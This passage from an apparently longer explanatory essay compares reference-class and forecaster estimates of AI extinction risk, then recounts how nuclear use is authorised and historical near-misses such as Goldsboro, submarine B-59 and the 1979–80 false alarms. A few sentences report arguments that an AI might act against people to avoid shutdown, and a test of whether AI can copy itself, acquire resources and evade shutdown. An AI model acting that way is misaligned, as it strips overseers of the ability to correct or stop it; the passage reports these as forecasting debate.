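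It is also unclear whether AI should count as one invention, because each new AI system, unlike another copy of a book, might have a fault that the others lack. Freitas-Groff's estimates of extinction risk rose by a factor of ten to a hundred when he assumed a constant, independent risk from each additional system, with companies, patents or publications as a proxy for their number. He notes that independence is unrealistic, because systems built in similar ways are likely to share faults and safeguards.

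### Inventions that can act without a user

The objection that earlier inventions couldn't act until someone used them implies that AI should be compared with a narrower class of inventions, those that looked capable of causing extinction and could go on causing harm with no further human decision. Very few inventions meet both conditions. The Morris worm acted by itself but threatened nobody's survival, nobody has made mirror bacteria, and nobody is known to have built Kahn's doomsday machine. One or two contagious pathogens altered in laboratories might arguably qualify.

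The formula gives 17% if *n* is 2, 25% if *n* is 1, and 50% if *n* is 0. The 50% is just the mean of the distribution that Freitas-Groff started with, so a forecaster who started at 1% would get 1%. Narrowing the class removes evidence that the risk is low without adding any evidence that it is high.

A condition should be part of the reference class's definition only if there is reason to think it affects the chance of extinction. Otherwise, as an optimist may point out, anyone could add conditions until no earlier invention qualified. Nuclear weapons, for example, were the first weapons to draw their energy from atomic nuclei, and AI is the first invention that can hold a conversation. There is reason to think the ability to act without a user does affect the chance of extinction, because a technology that needs a new decision for each attack gives people more chances to refuse.

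The earlier inventions are still relevant, because they are some evidence of how well people notice and respond to danger, whatever the technology. One compromise is to count each of them as a fraction of a relevant case. If each counts as a tenth, 81 inventions amount to 8.1 survivals and the formula gives 5.5%, while seven amount to 0.7 and it gives 29%. The figure of a tenth is made up, and a different forecaster could defend a half or a hundredth. But it seems fairer to state the disagreement this way than to argue over whether AI belongs in the class. The more human decisions an AI catastrophe would need, the larger the fraction should be.

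### What forecasters said in 2022

Forecasters can also estimate a probability by combining the record with everything else they know. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts in those risks, and others were superforecasters, people whose past forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions, had been unusually accurate. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median answers. The nuclear figures come from the superforecasters.

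| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
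| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |

The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction, so it would include some cases in which Vermeer thinks the species could recover.

Even the superforecasters, the more sceptical group, judged the risks from AI and nuclear weapons differently. They thought nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity by 2100, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median estimates for extinction by those for catastrophe suggests that roughly one nuclear catastrophe in fifty would lead to extinction, compared with more than one AI catastrophe in six.

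The philosopher Toby Ord gave much higher figures in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 0.1% for nuclear war and one in six overall. His definition is broader than extinction, so his figures are not directly comparable with the tournament's. Hadshar says that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between risks. That is wrong for AI and nuclear weapons, because Ord's ratio is a hundred to one and the superforecasters' is about five to one.

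Participants who gave low figures often stressed how hard it would be to kill almost everyone. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. Another thought that an AI system would have no more reason to exterminate people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea than raccoons, because neither would threaten it. Participants with higher figures replied that people might die as a side effect, for example if an AI system removed oxygen from the air to stop metal corroding. They also thought that an AI system might act against people to avoid being shut down, and that a single careless developer would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

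The teams also disagreed about whether people would let AI control critical systems. Some expected people to refuse because it would look risky, while others expected them to agree because AI would run the systems more efficiently. Optimists who rely on human checkpoints are assuming that the first group is right.

The superforecasters' low figures also reflected doubts about whether advanced AI would arrive in time. In a survey after the tournament, those who responded gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When the institute told them to assume that AGI arrived by 2070, their median rose to 1% for extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. Under the same assumption, the experts' median for 2100 rose from 2% to 6%, and their median for 2200 was 7%. Forecasters stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and several teams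 had doubted that scaling up existing methods would lead to AGI at all. The conditional figures are a better starting point for anyone who now finds that doubt less convincing.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to reward the forecaster, so the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. The people who predicted best gave lower estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, with medians of 0.088% for the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% for the top fifth of experts. Their lower estimates may reflect better judgement. But the top fifth of experts was only five people, and superforecasters were mainly good at predicting one another, which could just mean that they talk to each other a lot.

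### Why eight weeks of argument changed so little

The two groups had four months to persuade each other, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither materially changed the other's views. In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander suggested this was because many participants had perhaps never met the arguments about AI extinction before, and had to fit them in among a dozen other questions.

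The institute tested this in April and May 2023 by recruiting 22 people to spend eight weeks on AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven people who were concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

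The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned. The debate explains little of this five-point narrowing. Half of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice after the release of GPT-4.

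The groups also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants, who were 22.7 points apart, by an average of 1.2 points.

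A single finding could change the estimates by more than that average. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director explained that a positive finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But the sceptics thought such a finding had only about a 1% chance of occurring, so it hardly affected the average. Both sides accepted that the evidence would matter but disagreed about whether anyone would ever see it. If nobody found these abilities by 2030, the concerned group would become somewhat less worried.

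The two groups disagreed more deeply about which past cases to reason from. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. But both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of extinction or another severe harm from AI at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. They differed more on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group. Much of the difference in their risk estimates for 2100 is therefore about timing, and it offers little support for the idea that humanity will always manage its inventions.

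### The forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026 the institute asked them about AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under different assumptions about progress. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

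| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the experts estimated a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100. The median expert attributed two-thirds of the total risk to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow scenario. Converting these catastrophe figures into an extinction estimate would require assuming what share of catastrophes would leave no survivors. The figures also don't show whether experts have become more or less worried since 2022, because the institute surveyed a different panel and framed the question differently.

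Optimists and pessimists in the survey agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some thought that smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. This is plausible if the disasters come gradually, and the experts did expect smaller ones. Their median estimate was a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

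Freitas-Groff found a similar contrast between gradual and sudden change in the extinctions of large animals. Humans seem to have wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. A single rate for "dangerous inventions" doesn't account for such differences in speed.

Karger cautions that these tournament probabilities could be too high or too low, because researchers do not know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events from people. The difference between 0.1% and 1% is hard to grasp intuitively, and few people have practice telling them apart. The ratios between risks that the same group considered together are probably more informative than the individual probabilities.

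### Objections to taking the outside view

The 2023 debate is a fair test of the complaint about reference-class tennis. As Freitas-Groff hoped, reference classes did start a conversation, and the two sides understood each other, but they converged very little. The debate usefully identified what they disagreed about, but it gives little reason to expect that discussing reference classes further will produce agreement.

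In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky objects to how people use a reference class once they have chosen it. Defenders of base rates often point out that they beat intuition even when they feel wrong. This is true of building costs, but it lets defenders dismiss any objection as intuition. An engineer who says that a bridge has a different foundation is giving a reason, and the past performance of other bridges does not refute it. Freitas-Groff himself considers AGI riskier than his base rates imply.

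Another reader of his essay worried that the numbers would create a false sense of security, because AGI might threaten all carbon-based life, which nothing in the classes has done. The worry is reasonable, but calling AI unprecedented doesn't by itself show how dangerous it is.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, went further in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) and advised people to stop using the phrase "outside view". He argued that it had come to cover many habits, including extending trends, deferring to experts, drawing analogies and distrusting anything that sounds strange. Psychologists have evidence that starting from base rates improves forecasts, but people who use the phrase for the other habits give them credibility that this evidence doesn't support. The dispute over AI involves several of these habits. The Beta calculation uses a reference class, relying on a tournament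 median is deference, and the sceptics' belief that the world changes slowly is closer to a rule of thumb.

His advice is good, but a forecaster who follows it still has to defend the comparison, even if "I am comparing AI with 81 past inventions" is clearer than "I am taking the outside view". Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, whom Freitas-Groff cites, found that the best forecasters start from a base rate and adjust, but they studied questions whose answers were soon known. No one has shown that this method works for the first appearance of a new kind of agent.

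### Survivors and their records

Survivorship bias is a different problem. Nobody can observe their own extinction, so anyone who counts humanity's past inventions will find that humanity survived all of them, however dangerous they were.

If each of 81 inventions carried a 5% risk of extinction, about 16,000 out of a million planets would survive them all. If the risk were 0.1%, about 922,000 would. Survivors in both groups would see the same history of 81 inventions and no extinction. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that this kind of selection makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have prevented them from existing, an effect they called the anthropic shadow.

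Whether the record is worthless depends on how the historians reason. If they take their own existence as given and ask only how likely a perfect record is among survivors, the answer is 100% on both kinds of planet, so they can't use the record to work out which kind they live on. But a historian who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on can also consider that 98% of the surviving planets are safe ones. This second approach seems right, because safe planets are more likely to have historians. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, argues against the claim that selection biases the record. Philosophers still dispute how people should treat their own existence as evidence.

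Freitas-Groff thinks selection is a more serious problem for estimates of natural risks than for estimates of recent ones such as nuclear and biological weapons. Natural risks had to stay low for a very long time before humans could appear, and selection has less effect over a shorter period. If nuclear weapons had carried a 0.1% risk of extinction every year since 1945, more than nine in ten worlds with that risk would still have people in them.

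Forecasters can avoid most of the difficulty by starting with disasters that leave survivors. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts eleven events that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. Eleven events are enough to calculate a frequency, so the result depends much less on a prior. Forecasters must then judge how often a disaster of that size would escalate to extinction, which is a large step, but physical evidence can inform it.

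Nuclear war, too, would probably leave some people alive to record it. If deterrence had failed since 1945, people would therefore most likely have observed a nuclear war, and they have observed none.

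## How is the use of a nuclear weapon authorised?

The United States used its first two nuclear weapons, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, under a single military order. No rule required the president to approve each attack, and President Truman reserved the decision to himself only after the second bomb had fallen.

### August 1945

On 25 July 1945 Thomas Handy, the acting army chief of staff, ordered General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces in the Pacific, to drop the first bomb as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed. The possible targets were Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki. The Atomic Archive's text of the order, *Memo for General Carl Spaatz*, continues: "Additional bombs will be delivered on the above targets as soon as made ready". The order cited the approval of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and George Marshall, the army chief of staff, but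 not the president's.

Truman therefore didn't have to do anything for either attack to go ahead, though he could have stopped both. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) quotes Truman's memoir on an order to Spaatz "to continue operations as planned unless otherwise instructed". In the terms defence officials adopted much later, the president was on the loop rather than in it. Someone in that position can intervene only if they know what is about to happen, and Truman may not have known. On 24 July Stimson showed him a telegram saying that one bomb of the "tested type" would be ready about 6 August and a second about 24 August. It gave no date for the untested uranium bomb, which the air force dropped on Hiroshima. Truman could easily have expected one attack and then a pause of more than two weeks.

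In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the historian Alex Wellerstein treats the telegram as a possible source of confusion. In a summary of the book, *What You May Not Know About Truman*, he argues that the president had no forewarning of Nagasaki and had probably believed that Hiroshima was a military base. Historians have to infer Truman's beliefs from a few diaries and letters, and others read them differently from Wellerstein. It is much more certain that the bombing of Nagasaki needed no new presidential decision, because this follows from the wording of the order.

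On 10 August General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, told Marshall in a memo that a third bomb would be ready to drop after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote at the bottom: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

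The new rule allowed Truman to refuse a third attack, but he might not have done so. On 14 August, hours before he heard that Japan had surrendered, he told a British diplomat that he had "no alternative" but to order one, according to National Geographic (2020).

### Building, testing and deploying

Truman's rule had no physical enforcement. The early bombs had no locks, so anyone who held one could set it off. Truman therefore kept them away from the armed forces. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the weapons to a civilian commission, and when his defence secretary asked for them back in 1948, Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. In September 1948 the National Security Council adopted a policy that left the decision to the president.

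Civilian custody suited a slow-moving force. In the late 1940s the Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war. By 1957 it needed two hours. A crew cannot be ready that quickly if a civilian agency stores its bombs elsewhere. The armed forces gradually took custody, and the government had to find other ways of enforcing the president's decision.

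An American weapon now passes through these stages:

| Stage | Who decides | Fresh decision or standing order | Enforced or by rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | President, with money from Congress | Fresh consent every year | By rule, though Congress can withhold the money |
| Test | President, within limits set by Congress | Fresh | By rule |
| Deploy | President approves the plans and commanders carry them out | Standing until someone revises it | By rule |
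| Put on alert | President and senior commanders | Standing for land-based missiles and submarines on patrol | By rule |
| Warn | Officers who assess satellite and radar data | Fresh assessment under standing procedures | By rule |
| Advise | President chooses whom to consult | Fresh | Optional |
| Order | President alone | Fresh, usually a choice among prepared plans | By rule |
| Authenticate | Officers at headquarters, then the crews | Fresh check under standing procedures | Partly enforced, by codes |
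| Fire | At least two crew members | Standing duty to obey a valid order | Partly enforced, by locks and paired keys |

The early decisions take years and involve thousands of people, so there are many chances to object, and presidents have used them. George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert in 1991, and the United States stopped explosive testing the following year. But once a missile is in its silo on alert, it stays on alert unless someone decides to change that. An optimist who counts every stage as a checkpoint should give less weight to those where doing nothing leaves the weapon ready.

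### From a warning to an order

If satellites or radar detect an apparent attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) mentions an estimate that the warning and communication network behind this conference has about 250 separate systems. The officers describe the attack and the possible responses. A military aide who stays close to the president carries a satchel, the "football", which reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. The president can choose one of these plans or, if there is time, ask for another.

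To give the order, the president reads out identification codes from a card known as the "biscuit". Officers at the Pentagon check the codes. Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces, prepares to launch the weapons the chosen plan requires.

A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that, once the launch had been detected and the warning passed on, the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. This time limit assumes launch on warning, which means firing missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them on the ground. The warning might be false, as several were during the Cold War.

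The deadline comes partly from a choice of strategy. Submarines at sea would survive a first strike, so the president could wait and retaliate afterwards. Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. She also describes a proposal under which the president would decide during the attack but order the forces to act hours later. She thinks the armed forces are unlikely to adopt it, because it might weaken deterrence.

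### The president's sole authority

The US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement. Neither Congress, the defence secretary nor the armed forces can overrule that decision. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the chain of communication but not in the chain of command.

Officers may refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. Lawyers review the prepared plans in advance, which makes it harder for an officer to object when the president picks one. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training to be a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and later discharged him.

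People disagree about where this power comes from. The Congressional Research Service calls it inherent in the president's role as commander in chief. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, considers the legal grounds flimsy. The 1946 act deals with moving weapons from civilian to military custody, not with using them, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. He seems right that the arrangement owes more to policy and habit than to statute. The justification has also changed. Knight-Boyle shows that Truman took sole control to stop commanders from using the bomb, whereas defenders of sole control now argue mainly that one person can order retaliation quickly.

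One of the proposals Wellerstein reviews, by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter of the Union of Concerned Scientists, would also require consent from the next two people in the line of succession, usually the vice-president and the Speaker of the House. To stop an enemy from blocking retaliation by killing one of them, the proposal would let the president act alone if the others could not be reached. This exception would probably leave the ten-minute decision much as it is now. The extra approvals would mainly restrain a president who wanted to strike first, which is also where Dumbacher sees the best chance of reform.

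### Keys, codes and crews

The armed forces do not trust any other individual in this way. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and the second person must know enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act. Two officers share each underground control centre for Minuteman missiles. They must turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second centre normally has to send its own launch command as well. In 1978 launch officers told the journalist Ron Rosenbaum that one person could turn both keys with a spoon and a length of string, though that person would still have needed the other centre's launch command.

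The two-person rule applies to the crews but not to the president. Crews check whether an order is genuine, not whether it is wise, so two officers who follow procedure correctly will carry out even a terrible order if it is genuine.

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code. It interrupts the arming circuit inside the weapon, and on later models too many wrong guesses disable the weapon. President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, after members of Congress had found some of the weapons on allied aircraft with very few American guards. The locks provided some of the control that Truman had achieved through custody, since a soldier could now hold a weapon without being able to use it.

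Other weapons had no equivalent for decades. American submarine crews could physically launch their missiles without a code from outside until 1997, when the defence department finished fitting a coded control device. Until then, the requirement for presidential authorisation at sea was only a rule. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a leading scholar of nuclear command, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, so that nothing would delay a launch. If he was right, the lock did almost nothing to enforce authorisation, but the air force has denied that it ever used that code.

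The locks also enforce the president's authority only in part. According to Blair, the president's card proves identity but unlocks nothing. The military holds the codes that unlock the weapons, and officers at headquarters include them in the launch message. A rogue crew without that message faces a physical barrier, but the senior officers who can send it wait for the president mostly because a rule requires it.

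### Britain and Russia

In Britain the prime minister decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and the armed forces have no discretion once they receive the order. But the submarines that carry all of Britain's nuclear weapons have no locks that need a code from shore. Several crew members have to act together to fire a missile, and beyond that the country relies on its officers to obey. When the government considered locks in the 1960s, the Royal Navy objected that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might defy their orders.

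Russia appears to require more than one senior official to authorise a launch. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a communications case called a *cheget*. Wellerstein believes that at least two of the three must approve a launch, but says it is unknown whether the president must be one of them. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, describes a joint procedure involving all three. He also quotes Russian military doctrine, which reserves the decision to the president.

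Requiring a second approval adds little protection if the person giving it is not independent of the person who gave the first. China is thought to require the heads of two committees to agree, but at the time of Wellerstein's study the same man headed both.

### The always/never problem

A nuclear weapon must always work when its owner orders its use and never work otherwise. If it might fail when ordered, it may not deter anyone. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because steps that make one failure less likely tend to make the other more likely. For example, requiring a code to arm a weapon stops a thief from using it, but also stops a crew that has lost its copy of the code. Bill Clinton reportedly mislaid his identification codes for months, and might have struggled to give a valid order during that time.

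Requiring two officers to turn their keys makes a launch on a false order less likely, but it also makes a genuine order more likely to fail. Suppose each officer has a 1% chance of failing to act on a genuine order and a 1% chance of acting on a false one, and their mistakes are independent. If a launch needs both officers, a genuine order fails about 2% of the time and a false one succeeds 0.01% of the time. If either officer can launch alone, a genuine order fails 0.01% of the time and a false one succeeds about 2% of the time. Real officers share their training and see the same message, so they would often make the same mistake, and the second key offers less protection than in this example.

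A country with hundreds of weapons can require two keys everywhere because it can tolerate some failures among its crews. A failure at the top is harder to tolerate, because if an attack killed the president before the order went out, every crew might wait for a message that never came. Succession arrangements help only if a successor survives and can reach the forces.

Governments have therefore been tempted to delegate the authority in advance. Arceneaux notes that leaders cannot fire the weapons themselves, so every state must at some stage give its forces the ability to use them. He classifies countries by whether they do this in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one. Waiting until late protects best against unauthorised use but leaves the country more exposed to a surprise attack. He places Russia in the early-crisis group because he expects it to remove its technical locks as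 it mobilises. Such locks are strongest in peacetime, when people are least tempted to use the weapons.

### Authority given in advance

President Eisenhower worried that a Soviet attack could arrive before commanders reached him. In April 1956 he gave air defence forces permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he approved broader instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they had no time to consult the president or couldn't contact him. The decision was still formally his, but he had made it in advance, without knowing what the warning would look like, and commanders would have judged for themselves whether his conditions applied. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate who couldn't reach him might start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative.

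Separate standing orders, code-named Furtherance, required commanders to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. China would have been a target even if it had no part in the attack. At a meeting on the orders in October 1968, all of President Johnson's advisers present recommended major changes, and he removed much of the automatic response.

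The last formal delegation that Knight-Boyle identifies ended in 1992. It had allowed the commander of North American air defence to use low-yield weapons under strict conditions. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told her officials had gradually concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits. Better warning and communications also made it easier for presidents to take the authority back, which suggests that the always/never trade-off is not fixed. For example, a radio link that survives an attack can make a weapon more reliable without giving anyone else permission to fire it.

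Britain still gives instructions in advance. Each new prime minister handwrites four identical "letters of last resort", one for the captain of each missile submarine. The captain opens the letter only if he has lost contact with Britain and a series of checks suggests that the government has been destroyed. The letter may tell him to retaliate, to hold fire, to use his own judgement or to place the submarine under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread. A human still makes the decision, but unless the letter leaves it to the captain, that person is probably dead by the time he reads it and made the decision without knowing anything about the war.

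The Soviet Union relied on machines for part of the same task. Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, was supposed to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, the leaders would first have to activate the system in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for the light, radiation and ground shock of nuclear explosions, and the system would check whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and had lost contact with the General Staff, authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles.

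Some former officials told American researchers after the Cold War that the sensors could trigger the system directly, without the officers. Others said that the military leadership had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Yarynich's is the best-informed public account, and the journalist David Hoffman largely supports it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), so it is probably right about the system as built. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders know little about how much it has changed since.

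Yarynich thought that Perimeter made war less likely. Leaders who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, confident that someone would retaliate if the attack was real. Without it, they might feel they had to launch at once. The argument is serious because delegation relieves the pressure to decide within ten minutes. But it depends on the sensors being right and on the officers in the bunker being willing to doubt them, even when they are cut off from their commanders and their instruments indicate a nuclear attack on their country.

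## How reliably has the human decision prevented nuclear war?

Outsiders cannot know whether the officers in Perimeter's bunker would have doubted their instruments. The main evidence on how well human authorisation works under strain comes from false alarms, in which other officers had to doubt their instruments, and from accidents, including one in which a bomb went through most of its arming sequence without anyone deciding to arm it.

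### Goldsboro, 1961

In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. Nobody aboard had armed them, but the break-up triggered several arming steps that normally need a person, according to engineers' reports in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). The archive is a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents.

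As the aircraft broke apart, it pulled out the pins that kept the bombs' arming systems from starting. The first bomb came down by parachute and went most of the way through its arming sequence. Its arm/safe switch stayed in the safe position because moving it was the crew's job, and the bomb did not explode. The second bomb fell without a parachute, so a timer never started its high-voltage battery. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the electrical contacts that the bomb needed in order to explode.

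A device therefore kept the first bomb from detonating, while luck played a larger part with the second. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote in a memo quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2013) that three of the four safety devices had failed and that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The switch worked as designed, but switches of the same type had failed in other incidents. The sources are unusually good because engineers who had examined the wreckage wrote them for colleagues.

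The Joint Chiefs of Staff had earlier called the risk of an accidental explosion negligible, partly because a weapon needed four separate control mechanisms to detonate. In 1958 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". The Goldsboro accident undermined this reasoning because it operated several of the mechanisms at once. Crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium, and the air force stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on alert. Safety experts then set a limit of one accidental detonation in a million years for the whole arsenal, but in the 1970s Sandia's engineers found that they could not calculate how unsafe some of the weapons were.

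### A Soviet submarine, 1962

Goldsboro was an accident, but on 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 may briefly have wanted to fire its nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and American ships were dropping small explosive charges to force it to the surface.

*The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) printed the recollections of Vadim Orlov, an officer on board. Orlov said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that they would sink the Americans even if they died themselves. Savitsky then controlled his anger. He decided to surface after consulting Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer of the flotilla who was on board.

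Peace News compared Orlov's account with those of two other officers and found that all three say Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo and then changed his mind. Peace News considers it likely that Arkhipov helped persuade him. The National Security Archive calls Orlov's description of the torpedo order controversial. Popular retellings say Arkhipov saved the world by casting the only vote against firing, but Orlov's account doesn't describe a vote.

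Arkhipov played down his own part. His only known public statement is a talk in Moscow in October 1997, translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. He described a different danger, which arose after the submarine had surfaced and an American plane blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights. Arkhipov said that the captain might have dived on instinct, and that once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or around it. According to the National Security Archive, Arkhipov also saw the story of the near-launch as part of an attempt to discredit the Soviet armed forces, so he had a reason to minimise it.

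These accounts are old men's memories of a frightening day, and Russia has not declassified the documents that might settle the matter. If the officers are broadly right, people did prevent this attack. Savitsky needed the consent of two colleagues to fire, and he got time to calm down. But the danger also came from human judgement, which can lead a duty officer to reject a false alarm or a captain to decide that war has started.

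### False attacks on American screens, 1979 and 1980

During the Cold War, American warning officers relied on satellites, which detected the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars, which tracked the missiles. Because the two systems detected different things, a natural event that caused a false alarm in one would probably not cause one in the other. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) combined the data and sent its assessment to the Strategic Air Command and to command posts at the Pentagon and in Maryland.

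On 3 October 1979 a radar on the west coast falsely indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The Pentagon's duty officer did not call the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and the defence secretary into an emergency conference, because a second radar did not confirm the launch. William Odom, who worked for Brzezinski and was on the lower-level call, told him in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the officer should technically have done so. Odom found the call "chilling" and wondered how to spend the four or five minutes he might have left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

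Five weeks later, on 9 November, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. It was a simulation, produced by test software running on NORAD's computers, whose output had somehow passed into the live warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the usual account, in which a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

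Officers cancelled the alert because the satellites and radars showed no attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that relations with the Soviet Union were calm enough that people were sceptical from the start.

The date of the most famous detail is less certain. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. By his account, Odom called a third time, to say it was a false alarm, a minute before Brzezinski meant to ring President Carter. The archive's 2012 account places these calls on 9 November. But in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, connects them with another false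 alarm.

That alarm, on 3 June 1980, is the best documented. Podvig reconstructed it from declassified papers and a Senate investigation, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | Strategic Air Command's screens show 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 |
| 02:27 | Its duty officer sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
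| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| About 02:29 | The screens clear, and the crews shut down the engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | The screens show 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's screens show 200 missiles from submarines |
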